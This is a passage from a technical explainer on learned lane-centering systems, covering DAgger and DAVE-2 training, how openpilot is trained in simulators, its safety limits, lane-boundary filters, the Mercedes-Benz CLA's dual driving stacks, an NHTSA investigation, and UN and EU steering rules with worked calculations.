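Both bounds describe the worst case, and a car that drifts in a wide lane is usually far from it. The full form of the second bound is uεT, where u is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if an expert takes over immediately afterward. In the middle of a highway lane, u is small because a good driver can recover within a few steps. On a mountain road without a guardrail, u can be as large as T, and the second bound loses its advantage.

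Ross and colleagues propose a training method called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The network drives, and an expert supplies the correct action for each situation the network gets into. The program adds these answers to all the earlier examples, retrains the network, and repeats the cycle.

DAgger was tested in a racing game whose track floats in space. With plain imitation, the kart kept falling off however many laps the expert recorded, because the laps were nearly identical and contained few recoveries. The kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long.

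Doing the same on a public highway would mean letting a half-trained network make its mistakes in traffic.

### The shifted-camera remedy

ALVINN and DAVE-2 used a simpler remedy, adding shifted copies of the camera images to the training data. For the later ALVINN, Pomerleau's software shifted each image sideways in steps of 25 centimeters, up to 1.75 meters each way, and corrected the driver's steering for each of the 14 copies.

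The car that recorded DAVE-2's training data had three cameras behind the windshield. The training program treated the left camera's image as the center camera's view from a car that had drifted left in its lane. It replaced the driver's steering with a command that would return the car to its proper position and direction within two seconds. To simulate other offsets, or a car angled away from the direction of the road, the program warped the image from the nearest camera.

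The warping treats everything below the horizon as flat ground, so it distorts cars, poles and trees. Bojarski and colleagues did not consider this a big problem for training, but openpilot's developers later found that similar distortions could be one.

DAVE-2 thus learned recovery steering from a rule rather than from human drivers. Engineers decided that the car should be back in position in two seconds, but they applied this rule to the training examples instead of writing it into the car's software. They also chose which errors the network would practice on, using offsets that varied twice as much as those of human drivers. The network's own errors may be different, so the remedy falls somewhere between plain imitation and DAgger.

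### How openpilot steers

The measuring instrument in *OpenLKA*, openpilot, is itself a lane-centering system with a learned policy. Owners connect comma.ai's device to the car, and openpilot sends commands to the factory steering. comma.ai publishes far more about how it trains openpilot than Tesla does about its learned system. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) explains the training method.

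The policy consists of two networks. An image network reduces the pictures from two road-facing cameras to a compact set of numbers. comma.ai trains it on recorded drives to predict the lane lines, the road edges, the vehicle ahead and the car's future path, then freezes its weights so that later training doesn't change them. The second network is a small transformer, a type of network suited to sequences. It takes the image network's numbers from the last two seconds and outputs a desired curvature and acceleration. Separate code limits the steering command before it reaches the car.

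openpilot shows its predicted lane lines on the display but never uses them to steer. When its confidence in the lines was low in *OpenLKA*, its estimate of where the paint was was therefore uncertain, but it might still have steered well. The lines probably do influence the steering indirectly, though, because the transformer works from the output of a network that learned to find them.

### Two simulators and a supervisor

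Comma.ai trains the transformer in simulation, where it can learn from its own driving mistakes without risking a crash. Goff and colleagues compare two simulators, both built from recordings of real driving.

The first uses reprojected images. Software estimates the distance to every point in a recorded image, then redraws the scene from a slightly different position. If the policy steers half a meter left of the recorded path, the next image shows the road from there. Unlike DAVE-2's warping, this method does not assume flat ground, but it does treat the scene as frozen, so a driver in the next lane won't react if the simulated car swerves toward them. The software also has to fill in whatever was hidden in the original image, and the lighting looks wrong at night. To keep such flaws small, comma.ai usually limits the simulated car to within four meters of its recorded position.

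The second simulator is a learned world model, a network that generates the next image itself. The paper's main version was trained on 400,000 one-minute recordings, about 6,700 hours of driving. Five times per simulated second, it takes the last two seconds of images and the car's next position and produces an image of what the camera would record there. When the researchers commanded a half-meter shift to one side, the generated video showed only part of the shift.

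Both simulators produce images, but the policy also needs correct answers to learn from. A supervising model provides these, taking the role of the expert in DAgger. It receives the recent past and one second of the original recording from a few seconds later, which shows where the human driver ended up. It then plans a path from the simulated car's current position to that later position.

Suppose the policy has drifted half a meter to the right, and the recording shows the human driver in the middle of the lane five seconds later. The supervisor's path leads back to the middle, so the policy should steer slightly left. It has to learn to make this correction from the past two seconds alone. Goff and colleagues report that without information about the future, the supervisor does not steer back from a bad position.

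DAVE-2's engineers chose how quickly the car should return to its path. In openpilot, the supervising model learned this from recorded driving.

### Shortcut learning

Reprojected images contain visual flaws that grow with the simulated car's distance from the human driver's recorded path. The correct steering depends on the same distance, because the supervisor steers the car back toward that path. The policy can therefore learn to steer from the flaws instead of the road. It would then do well in the simulator but fail to recover in a real car, where the flaws are missing.

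Goff and colleagues found that their policy exploited these flaws, a problem known as shortcut learning. To counter this, they add noise to the image network's output during training, which limits that output to about 700 bits of information. This leaves little room for subtle image flaws to reach the transformer. They report no comparison with and without the limit, so it is unclear how much it helped.

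### Better predictions, worse driving

The researchers then compared three versions of the policy. One learned off-policy, by imitating recorded drives, and the other two learned on-policy, from their own driving in one of the two simulators. The main tests took place in MetaDrive, a separate simulator with hand-built scenes. In 24 scenarios, the car started slightly out of position and had to settle where a human driver would. In another 20, it had to complete a lane change.

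| | Off-policy | On-policy, reprojected images | On-policy, world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled in its lane | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed the lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Average error in predicting the path on recorded drives | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The policy that predicted the recorded paths best was by far the worst at driving. Its small errors led it into situations missing from its training data. Choosing a steering network by its error on recorded images could therefore mean picking the wrong one.

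The tests show that on-policy training works, but not how reliable the trained network is. Even if the 24 scenarios were a random sample of roads, passing all of them would only rule out a failure rate above about 12%, with 95% confidence. The scenarios also involved small initial errors and none of the worn paint or rain that caused trouble in *OpenLKA*.

comma.ai also gave both on-policy versions to a group of 500 users for about two months:

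| | Reprojected images | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 47,047 | 40,026 |
| Share of driving time with openpilot engaged | 27.6% | 29.9% |
| Share of distance with openpilot engaged | 48.1% | 52.5% |

The shares of distance are much higher than the shares of time because people used openpilot mostly on fast roads. Their average speed with it engaged was about two and a half times their speed without it. The figures suggest that drivers found both versions useful, but provide little information about safety. A driver may leave a system on because it steers well or because they have stopped paying attention, and the paper does not report how often drivers had to correct the steering.

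### Hand-written rules leave the steering but stay in the speed control

Earlier versions of openpilot predicted the path a human would take, and a hand-written model predictive controller worked out how to follow it. According to comma.ai's release notes for *openpilot 0.10*, the company had already removed this controller from the car's steering software but still used it to compute the correct outputs during training. Version 0.10 replaced it in training with the supervising model.

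Until version 0.11, comma.ai used reprojected images to train the policies it released. *openpilot 0.11* introduced the first one trained entirely in the world model. *comma.ai openpilot*, a technical summary by an outside developer, dates the release to March 17, 2026. The world model now had two billion weights and had trained on 2.5 million minutes of video, about six times as much as in the 2025 paper. To prepare the policy for real cars, comma.ai also simulated disturbances such as steering lag and unexpected sideways acceleration.

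comma.ai expects the new simulator to end shortcut learning as long as the policy is smaller than the world model. The reasoning is that a small network cannot learn all the quirks of a much larger one. That is plausible, but a policy needs only one quirk that gives away the answer.

The learned simulator also helped with speed control. Reprojected images could show only small changes in the car's position along the road, so the policy got little training in speeding up or slowing down, and earlier models did not reliably choose a sensible highway speed. In version 0.11, users could let the learned policy control speed in "Experimental" mode. The default mode in version 0.10 still used a hand-written rule to follow the vehicle ahead, based on a network's estimate of that vehicle's position.

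That estimate was weak around stopped cars. Before version 0.10, comma.ai's training program ignored 78% of low-speed images when teaching the network to detect the vehicle ahead. The release cut that share to 52%. The company then tested the change in 25 simulated approaches to a stopped car.

### Lao Siji and its speed rule

In *Lao Siji* (2026), Gao, Liu and colleagues show how much such a rule can matter. In November 2026 they published a version of openpilot adapted for a driving competition, where it came third. The competition was held in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator that reconstructs scenes from real drives. The openpilot model they started from has about 380 million weights, roughly 1,500 times as many as DAVE-2. They kept its image network frozen and trained only 5% of the combined model, including a new part that lets it follow a route.

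Their training resembles DAgger. The policy drives in the simulator, and a program with access to a map computes a path back to the lane from wherever the car ends up. This training affects only the steering. A hand-written layer sets the speed to the lowest of three values: the desired cruising speed, the speed at which the car can take the next bend within a limit on sideways acceleration, and a safe speed for following the vehicle ahead. The second value comes from the conventional controller's formula, v = √(a·R).

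The researchers tested each version in 433 scenes. A scene scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed at least four meters from its route. Otherwise, the score depended on how far the car got.

| Version | Average score | Scenes scored zero | Left road or route | Front collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot as released | 0.38 | 247 | 132 | 38 |
| After further training on recorded drives | 0.77 | 91 | 56 | 15 |
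| Lao Siji | 0.91 | 35 | 16 | 15 |
| Lao Siji without the rule for the vehicle ahead | 0.76 | 103 | 19 | 76 |

The remaining zeros are mostly side contacts and failures that the researchers could not classify.

The first row understates how well openpilot does its job, which is to keep a lane and follow traffic. Many scenes required turns at intersections, which it cannot make. The simulator also caused some of the failures. Four other driving networks that had never trained in AlpaSim scored zero in at least half of the scenes. Lao Siji scored 0.96 in highway cruising and in city lane following, but 0.72 in left turns.

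After practice in the simulator, the car left the road or route 16 times instead of 56, but front collisions stayed at 15. The simple rule for the vehicle ahead prevented about 60 collisions. However, none of the corrected paths in the simulator practice slowed the car down, so the results don't show whether a policy could learn to brake from such practice. The same 433 scenes were also used to choose between versions, which probably makes the scores somewhat too high.

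In one of their side experiments, a version trained longer on recorded drives predicted human paths more accurately but caused more collisions and left the road more often, which supports the finding of Goff and colleagues.

Replayed traffic is another source of error in AlpaSim, because the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. If the policy stops correctly but sets off later than the human driver did, the car behind can drive into it. A low score can therefore be due as much to the simulation as to the driving.

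Security researchers have also tested deliberately altered road surfaces. In simulation, patterns that look to a person like dirt or a road repair have caused lane-centering networks, including an older version of openpilot, to steer out of the lane. These tests show that the weakness exists, but they do not measure how often a driver would encounter it.

### The 2026 investigation of openpilot

On September 21, 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot and the three generations of devices that run it, about 30,000 in all. 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), an article in the Chinese automotive press, reports five crashes with three deaths and eleven injuries. According to NHTSA's preliminary information, the cars may have failed to detect or respond to stopped, slow or merging vehicles in their lane. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert,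 2026) describes all five as crashes into stopped vehicles.

A Toyota RAV4 hit a parked police car that had its warning lights on, apparently in Louisiana in February 2026, and two passengers in the back seat died. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026) reports that the RAV4 was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot that outside developers had modified.

NHTSA has not reached a conclusion. A device that was switched on may not have been controlling the car, and a modified version of openpilot may behave differently from comma.ai's own. If the preliminary account is right, though, the problem was in detecting vehicles or braking for them. Better lane centering would not have helped, because a centered car will still hit a vehicle stopped in its lane unless the system or the driver brakes. comma.ai warns on its website that stopped vehicles in the lane can affect openpilot's cruise control, and that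 openpilot limits how hard it brakes.

### Rule-based and learned steering on the same course

Few studies test a hand-written controller and a trained one under the same conditions. Hong, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-driven Comparative Study of End-to-End and Rule-based Control*, started with a system that detected lane markings with a network and used hand-written rules to set steering and speed. They recorded its camera images and commands, then trained a second network to predict the commands directly from the images.

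The second network predicted steering accurately, but it became unstable in the real world when it strayed from the ideal path. It followed the lane steadily after further training with examples of recovery.

The network learned to copy the rule-based system, so this experiment could hardly have shown that learned steering is better. If the rule-based system had followed a tar seam in the recordings, the network would have learned to do the same. The result does show that a modern network still needs examples of recovery, a need Pomerleau pointed out in 1989.

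Many comparisons use model cars, which are cheap and safe to crash, on indoor tracks. Their results transfer poorly to real cars, partly because of speed. During a steering delay of a tenth of a second, a model car driving at half a meter per second travels five centimeters, while a real car at 100 km/h travels 2.8 meters. Model cars also rarely corner hard enough for their tires to slip or their steering to reach a limit, so these tests are unlikely to reproduce the kind of failure that sent the Ioniq 5 wide in a sharp bend.

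The track is also easier than a real road. Its lines are usually clean tape on an even floor, with no rain, trucks or old markings. On a short loop, a network can do well by memorizing the course, so its performance there is a poor guide to how it would drive on a new road. The hand-written controller in such tests often lacks the filtering and years of tuning of a production system, so beating it is not strong evidence that a network would beat the rules in a real car.

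## Fixed limits around a learned controller

Engineers can let a network steer and still use hand-written rules, in separate code that checks or limits the network's commands before they reach the steering. These designs differ mainly in how much information about the road the checking code has. openpilot's safety code has none, while a lane-boundary filter has the position of the lines. The second set of driving software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA does its own perception and planning.

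### openpilot's safety code

openpilot's commands reach the car through the panda, a small board with its own processor that connects comma.ai's device to the CAN bus. The neural network runs on a different processor. According to *opendbc*, the documentation of comma.ai's code for controlling cars, the panda starts in a silent mode and cannot send anything until openpilot selects a safety mode.

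After that, a single variable determines whether control commands may pass. comma.ai explains in a blog post, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, that switching on cruise control lets commands through and canceling it blocks them. Pressing the brake must always block them immediately, whatever the network outputs.

The panda also limits the commands it lets through. openpilot steers with messages that the carmaker designed for its own assistance systems, so the limits built into the factory steering apply as well. comma.ai tested what happens when a car receives wrong commands, then added limits of its own. *Safety*, a page of openpilot's documentation, gives the two requirements behind the panda's code: the driver must be able to retake control at once with the brake or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely.

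Such code is much easier to test than a network because its inputs are a few numbers, such as the speed, the brake signal and the requested steering. comma.ai tests it for every supported car variant, and the tests have to run every line. The tests can't cover every combination of inputs, but an engineer can write down the right response to each combination, which nobody can do for camera images.

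### Is it always safe to do nothing?

comma.ai concludes that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network, and it tells owners they are free to experiment with the model. In the terms of ISO 26262, this is a reasonable claim. If the network crashes or outputs random steering, the panda keeps the commands within its limits and the driver can take over. But when a network mistakes a tar seam for a lane line, nothing is broken, so the claim does not cover that error.

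The claim also rests on the premise that in a Level 2 system "doing nothing is always a safe option". This premise keeps the panda simple, because its code can block any command without knowing where the road goes, and the driver will supply any missing steering or braking.

The premise is weakest in a bend, where a car can cross the line about a second after its steering straightens. Becker and colleagues did not rate too little steering as harmless, even with an attentive driver. Stopped vehicles, the subject of NHTSA's investigation of openpilot, pose the same problem because the panda has no rule against a missing brake command.

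comma.ai's answer is that the driver must always be paying attention, which is the first principle of its safety model. It also calls alertness necessary but not sufficient. That is consistent, but the code that monitors the driver runs outside the panda, and openpilot's *Limitations* page warns that it cannot always detect a tired or inattentive driver. The steering limits work without the network, but they protect people only if someone is watching the road.

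comma.ai tells developers of modified versions not to weaken the driver monitoring or the limits, and it bans those who do from its servers. A ban does not stop their software from steering a car.

### One meter in 0.9 seconds

openpilot's documentation puts a number on "too quickly". At the strongest steering the limits allow, the car needs 0.9 seconds to move one meter off its path. comma.ai takes the steering limits from ISO 11270, a standard for lane-keeping assist published as ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2014).

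Under that standard, a lane-keeping action must not cause more than 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration. The standard also recommends that lateral jerk, averaged over half a second, not exceed 5 m/s³.

If a car is driving straight and the full 3 m/s² starts at once, the time to move a distance y sideways is

t = √(2y / a) = √(2 / 3) = 0.82 seconds for one meter

If the acceleration instead builds steadily at 5 m/s³, it takes 0.6 seconds to reach 3 m/s². By then the car has moved 5 × 0.6³ / 6 = 0.18 meters and is moving sideways at 5 × 0.6² / 2 = 0.9 m/s. It covers the remaining 0.82 meters in 0.50 seconds, for a total of 1.10 seconds.

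The documented 0.9 seconds lies between the two results. comma.ai does not show its calculation, but the half-second average probably explains the figure. An average of 5 m/s³ over half a second allows the acceleration to rise by 2.5 m/s², and the whole rise can happen at once. The acceleration can reach 3 m/s² half a second later. A car that does this moves one meter in 0.88 seconds.

The three cases differ more in what they leave for the driver to do. The table uses the 0.7 seconds that distracted drivers needed to start steering after a warning:

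| How the acceleration builds up | Time to move 1 m | Offset after 0.7 s | Sideways speed after 0.7 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² at once | 0.82 s | 74 cm | 2.1 m/s |
| 2.5 m/s² at once, 3 m/s² after half a second | 0.88 s | 62 cm | 1.85 m/s |
| Steadily, at 5 m/s³ | 1.10 s | 29 cm | 1.2 m/s |

In the middle case, a 1.8-meter-wide car that started at the center of a 3.6-meter lane is 28 centimeters from the line after 0.7 seconds. If the driver only brakes, the panda blocks further steering commands, but the car is already angled toward the line and reaches it about 0.15 seconds later. Even if the driver instantly steers back at 5 m/s², the car goes about six centimeters over the line. With the steady build-up, the same correction stops the drift almost half a meter short of the line. Time to one meter therefore overstates the margin the limits leave, and how the acceleration builds up matters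 as much as its maximum.

These figures assume a straight, level road, constant speed, and steering and tires that respond without delay. A real car responds more slowly, which gives the driver a little extra time. In a bend, the error can be larger. If a left-hand bend requires 1.5 m/s² to the left and the system steers right at 3 m/s², the car accelerates away from its lane at 4.5 m/s². Without a jerk limit, it would be a meter off course after 0.67 seconds. If the acceleration builds up steadily at 5 m/s³, this takes 1.06 seconds, barely less than on a straight road.

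openpilot is also a lane-centering system, and it borrows these limits from a standard for something else. ISO is revising the standard, and the scope of the new edition, also titled *Intelligent transport systems*, explicitly excludes sustained steering. The 2014 edition requires lane-keeping actions to fade out smoothly when the system goes into standby. That requirement sits awkwardly with the premise that doing nothing is always safe, since it treats a sudden loss of steering as something to avoid.

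### A filter that holds the car inside its lane

openpilot's cap treats steering toward the lane center and steering toward a ditch alike. With the position of the lane, a guard can tell them apart. Vörös, Li and colleagues, in *Lane-Keeping Guardian with Safety Filter* (2025), built a filter that leaves the steering alone unless the car is about to leave its lane.

The filter relies on a control barrier function, h, a number calculated from the car's position and direction. It is positive when the car is safe, zero at the edge of the safe region and negative outside it. The filter accepts any steering angle for which

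dh/dt ≥ −α₀h

where α₀ is a setting, equal to 1 per second in the tests. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the rate at which it may fall also approaches zero. A car that starts inside the safe region therefore stays there, provided it responds to steering as the model predicts.

Vörös and colleagues describe the car by its sideways position y, measured at the rear axle, and its angle to the lane, ψ. Both are positive to the left. With the bicycle model from the conventional controller, the condition becomes

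(∂h/∂y)·v·sin ψ + (∂h/∂ψ)·(v / L)·tan δ ≥ −α₀h

The first term is the effect of the car's current drift, and the second is the effect of steering. Only the steering angle δ can be chosen freely, so the condition limits that angle. The filter needs hardly any computation to enforce this limit. If the requested angle is within the limit, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it replaces it with the limit, which is the smallest change that keeps the car safe.

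To define h, the researchers started with the requirement that all four corners of the car stay between the lines. The safe region then has sharp corners, which the method cannot handle, so they used a large ellipse that fits inside it. For their test car, which is 1.8 meters wide and 4 meters long, in a lane 3.5 meters wide, the formula is

h = 0.0606 − ψ² − 0.470ψy − 0.168y²

Suppose the car is traveling at 10 m/s and points 0.02 radians, or about one degree, to the left. The condition then gives these limits:

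| Distance left of the lane center | Steering that the filter allows |
|---|---|
| 0.1 m | Up to 9° left |
| 0.3 m | Up to 1.8° left |
| 0.4 m | Straight ahead or to the right |
| 0.5 m | At least 1.3° to the right |

In a simulation at 8 m/s, a steering signal that swung five degrees each way repeatedly took the car over the lines. With the filter, the car stayed in its lane. The car started at an angle of 14.3 degrees, just outside the ellipse, which required an initial correction of about 4 m/s². After that, the sideways acceleration did not exceed about 2 m/s².

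The researchers then had a person drive the test car on a closed track at 6, 8 and 10 m/s and try to steer it out of the lane. The filter kept the car in the lane at all three speeds, with less than 2 m/s² of sideways acceleration. The car's position and angle went slightly outside the ellipse in places, but the ellipse is smaller than the real safe region. When the car is parallel to the lane, h reaches zero 60 centimeters from the center, although the car has 85 centimeters of room on each side.

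The tests are good evidence for the steering part of the method at low speed (10 m/s, or 36 km/h). Vörös and colleagues note that for higher speeds, the model would have to include tire behavior and the flexibility of the steering system.

The tests provide no evidence about lane detection, because there was no painted lane. The computer created a virtual one around the car at the start of each run, and precise satellite positioning located the car in it 200 times a second. On a public road, a camera would usually have to find the boundary, and the 25-centimeter margin would have to cover errors from both the camera and the vehicle model. If the camera places the right-hand line a meter too far out, the car can leave its lane while h is still positive. If it mistakes a tar seam a meter inside the lane for the line, the filter pushes the car away from the seam, even when the network or driver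 is steering correctly. openpilot's cap cannot cause an unwanted push like this, because it never adds steering.

The mathematics is the same whether the steering request comes from a person or a network, so the method should also work for a learned controller. But if the filter takes its lane lines from the network that steers, one mistake in those lines can cause errors in both. A separate detector or a map would reduce that risk. The filter would also need a signal when a lane change is deliberate, a decision that Vörös and colleagues leave to other software.

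### Two driving systems in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

NVIDIA, which built DAVE-2 as a single network, now pairs its networks with conventional software. It worked with Mercedes-Benz to develop MB.Drive Assist Pro, a Level 2 system that drives through city traffic under the driver's supervision. La Rocco reports in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* (2026) that the system has launched in China and North America and is due in Stuttgart and Munich at the end of 2026.

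In its announcement for the CLA, NVIDIA describes two software stacks. An end-to-end AI stack does the core driving, and a "classical safety stack" runs in parallel to provide redundancy and guardrails. According to NVIDIA's product page, the safety stack has its own safety-certified perception and planning.

NVIDIA's executives have given slightly different accounts of what happens when the stacks disagree. In a January 2026 speech, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, chief executive Jensen Huang described a switch between the two. A "policy and safety evaluator" lets the learned stack drive when it is confident that the stack can handle the situation, and otherwise returns control to the classical stack.

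Ralf Herrtwich, who directs automotive software at NVIDIA in Germany, told DVN (2026), a newsletter on vehicle sensors, that the classical stack can act as a filter. It checks whether each path the learned model generates is safe to drive. It can accept paths that it would never have planned itself, so the car could follow an unusual path around a parked van as long as the rules detect no danger.

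In both accounts, the conventional part of the system can override the learned part. In *Level 4 self-driving cars may come to Europe next year* (Davies, 2026), Ali Kani, who heads NVIDIA's automotive business, says the company does not depend on the AI model alone. The network is the same worldwide, while engineers adapt the rules to each country.

When the network is wrong but confident, a switch based on the network's own confidence would leave it in control, whereas a filter could still reject its path. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in the lane detector that Wang, Ding and colleagues examined. Huang was speaking about the CLA, whereas Herrtwich was answering a question about Level 4 automation, so the CLA may not work exactly as Herrtwich described.

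NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions only "independent safety checks". In a post about robotaxis, NVIDIA describes its guardrails as rule-based functions, including emergency braking, collision warning and lane departure warning. Neither source gives thresholds, such as how close a path may come to a barrier before the software rejects it.

Herrtwich estimated that the classical stack filters out perhaps 2% of the model's output, and expected this to fall to 0.2% within a few versions. The 2% figure is an assumption, not a test result. If the model proposed ten paths a second, it would mean a rejection every five seconds on average, probably bunched in difficult scenes. A falling rate would be hard to interpret, because it could come from a better network or a more lenient filter. Neither rate includes the unsafe paths that the filter lets through.

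It is also unclear how independent the second stack is. Herrtwich called it classical "for example in its planning components", so its perception may still be learned. NVIDIA writes in a safety report that the older, modular approach to automated driving used several neural networks for perception. The rule-based check on a path may therefore rely on another network's estimate of where the lane is. If the two networks were trained on similar images, both could mistake a wet tar seam for a lane marking.

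Kani said that the safety stack "will make sure you never make a mistake". No guard that has to perceive the road can guarantee that. The more modest claim that rules help has better support, since Lao Siji had far fewer front collisions in simulation with its hand-written rule for the vehicle ahead. But that rule only set the car's speed and did not check its path.

According to NVIDIA's safety report, a Level 2 system returns control to the driver if the electronics fail, while a Level 4 system has to keep driving until it reaches a safe state. The CLA has more software than openpilot, but both rely on the driver as the last resort.

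### Errors that stay within the limits

Suppose a car with a learned controller makes the mistake described earlier at a highway exit and moves 1.8 meters right, toward the barrier. At 100 km/h, making this move over four seconds, or 111 meters, requires only 0.45 m/s² of sideways acceleration, which is 15% of the ISO limit. The jerk can also stay far below its limit.

openpilot's cap would not affect this drift, and the *Limitations* page warns that openpilot may not steer around construction barriers and can have trouble where lanes split. The lane-boundary filter would stop the drift if it had the true line from a map, but not if it accepted the outer line of the exit as the boundary. The CLA's second stack should reject the path if it detects the barrier.

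The guards respond to other errors as follows. The last column is based on NVIDIA's descriptions, not on tests.

| Error | openpilot's cap | Lane-boundary filter | Second driving stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden, hard steering | Slows it to about 1 m in 0.9 s | Stops the car at the boundary | Should reject the path |
| Slow drift over a correctly detected line | No effect | Stops the car at the boundary | Should reject the path |
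| Slow drift after a misread line | No effect | No effect if it uses the same reading | Depends on its own perception |
| No braking for a stopped vehicle | No effect | No effect | Should brake if it detects the vehicle |

Engineers could lower the cap on sideways acceleration to give the driver more time, but the car would then have to take bends more slowly. Under a cap of a, the car takes √(2/a) seconds to move one meter off a straight path, and it can hold a bend of radius R at up to √(a·R) meters per second. The product of the two is √(2R), which doesn't depend on a, so doubling the driver's time halves the maximum speed in the bend. For a radius of 250 meters, a cap of 3 m/s² allows 99 km/h, and a cap of 0.75 m/s² allows 49 km/h. Production systems such as the Ioniq 5's already run wide in some sharp bends.

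A tighter jerk limit restricts the car less. At 2 m/s³ instead of 5, the car takes 1.44 seconds to move a meter sideways instead of 1.10, and its top speed in a steady bend stays the same. But it could run wide when entering a bend. On the road described earlier, which tightens to a 150-meter radius over 50 meters, a car at 90 km/h needs 2.1 m/s³ and would begin to run wide under the tighter limit.

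Neither change would prevent the drift at the exit. A cap low enough to prevent it, below 0.45 m/s², would limit the car to about 38 km/h in the 250-meter bend.

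## The UN and European rules for steering assistance

openpilot takes its limits of 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration and 5 m/s³ of jerk from a voluntary ISO standard. In much of the world, the same two limits are also law for lane centering, under UN Regulation 79 on steering equipment. The countries that apply the regulation, including those of the EU, use type approval, so a carmaker needs permission from a public authority before it can sell a car with the system. Each country recognizes approvals that another has granted under the same regulation.

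An authority can approve lane keeping only if it can check what the system does. Regulation 79 and the EU's rule on emergency lane keeping define that behavior mostly in numbers that a test engineer can measure. UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that control both steering and speed, depends far more on the carmaker's evidence of how it designed, tested and monitored the system.

### Corrective steering and lane centering in Regulation 79

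Regulation 79 sorts steering functions by how long they act and who decides on a maneuver. The categories and limits below come from its 03 series of amendments, which the Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 90/01* reproduces. The regulation is now in its 04 series.

| Category | What the system does | Can Regulation 79 approve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective steering | Steers briefly, for example to stop a lane departure | Yes |
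| A | Helps with parking at up to 10 km/h | Yes |
| B1 | Helps the driver keep the car in its lane | Yes |
| B2 | Keeps the car in its lane for long periods without further commands | No |
| C | Changes lanes when the driver commands it | Yes |
| D | Suggests a lane change and waits for the driver to confirm it | No |
| E | Decides on maneuvers and carries them out by itself | No |

Lane-keeping assist counts as corrective steering. The car must show a visual signal for each correction and sound a warning if a correction lasts more than 10 seconds. If it makes more than one correction within three minutes and the driver hasn't steered during them, it must also sound a warning from the second correction on. The driver in the earlier example, who was looking at a phone while the car drifted to one line and then the other, would hear the warning at the second line. From the third correction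 on, each warning must last at least 10 seconds longer than the one before.

Lane centering falls under category B1. The regulation requires the car to aim for the middle of the lane only while automatic lane changing is on standby. Otherwise the car just has to stay between the lines, as long as the sideways acceleration is below a maximum the carmaker declares.

For speeds between 60 and 100 km/h, the carmaker can declare any maximum lateral acceleration from 0.5 to 3 m/s². At 100 km/h, a system with a maximum of 3 m/s² has to hold a bend with a radius of 257 meters. One with a maximum of 0.5 m/s² only has to hold a bend with a radius of about 1,540 meters, which is nearly straight. Both can have the same approval, so a buyer can learn little from the approval alone about how well a car handles bends.

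The driver must be able to override the assistance with a force of no more than 50 newtons. On a typical steering wheel, that is about 9 newton-meters, three times the torque cap that Bijinepalli and colleagues chose for their controller.

If the driver lets go of the wheel, a B1 system must show a warning within 15 seconds and add a sound within 30. It must switch off no later than 30 seconds after the sound starts. At 100 km/h, a car can therefore travel almost 1.7 kilometers with no hands on the wheel before the system switches off.

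### The EU's rule on emergency lane keeping

The EU requires new cars to have a lane-keeping system that meets *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021). The system combines a lane departure warning with a function that steers the car or brakes individual wheels to bring it back into its lane. The UN has since adopted the rule as Regulation 178, according to *Emergency Lane Keeping Systems (ELKS): Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2025), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

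| | Warning | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 65 to 130 km/h | 70 to 130 km/h |
| Sideways drift | 0.1 to 0.5 m/s | 0.2 to 0.5 m/s, or 0.2 to 0.3 m/s above 100 km/h |
| Lane markings | Solid and dashed | Solid only |
| Latest point at which it must work | 0.3 m past the line | 0.3 m past the line |

These are minimum requirements for straight, flat, dry roads with markings in good condition. The one-degree drift described at the start is just inside the range at 100 km/h but outside it at 110 km/h, where the car doesn't have to correct the drift.

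Dashed lines are exempt from correction because drivers may cross them, and current technology has trouble detecting whether a crossing is deliberate. The Commission expected unnecessary corrections to lead drivers to switch the system off. The exemption is therefore sensible, but it excludes many drifts into a neighboring lane.

The carmaker may provide an off switch. Switching off the whole system must take at least two deliberate steps, such as selecting and confirming a menu option, and it must turn back on each time the driver starts the car. Drivers must be able to silence just the warning sound more easily than that. A light must stay on while the system is off.

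### One test run at 72 km/h

In the test for corrections, the car drives at 72 km/h (20 m/s) beside a solid line. The driver steers through a gentle curve with a radius of at least 1,200 meters to angle the car toward the line, then stops applying force to the wheel. The car passes if its outer tire goes no more than 30 centimeters past the inner edge of the line.

To drift at 0.5 m/s, the car has to point 0.025 radians, or 1.4 degrees, toward the line. On a 1,200-meter radius, that takes 30 meters of driving. If the car is 1.8 meters wide and starts in the middle of a 3.5-meter lane, the run without any correction looks like this:

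| Time since the curve began | Gap between tire and line | State of the car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.85 m | Driving parallel to the line |
| 1.5 s | 0.48 m | Driver releases the wheel |
| 2.45 s | 0 m | Tire reaches the line |
| 3.05 s | 0.30 m past the line | Limit of the test |

A system that starts to steer when the tire reaches the line has 30 centimeters in which to stop the drift. The sideways acceleration it needs is

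a = 0.5² / (2 × 0.3) = 0.42 m/s²

This is a gentle correction. If the system starts half a second later, only five centimeters remain and it needs 2.5 m/s². The test therefore mainly checks whether the system detects the line and responds in time, and hardly tests how strongly it can steer.

The full test covers four combinations of drift direction (left or right) and drift speed (0.2 or 0.5 m/s). If failures were random, a system that failed one run in three would still pass all four about 20% of the time. For the rest of the speed range, up to 130 km/h, the carmaker may use documents instead of more runs to show compliance.

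The test road also has none of the faded paint, poor contrast or sharp bends that were the main conditions in the failures Wang, Wang and colleagues studied. Outside the listed conditions, the car may perform worse, but the system must not "unreasonably switch the control strategy". A safety audit has to cover how the system behaves outside those conditions, so even this rule relies partly on documents.

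### System boundaries in Regulation 171

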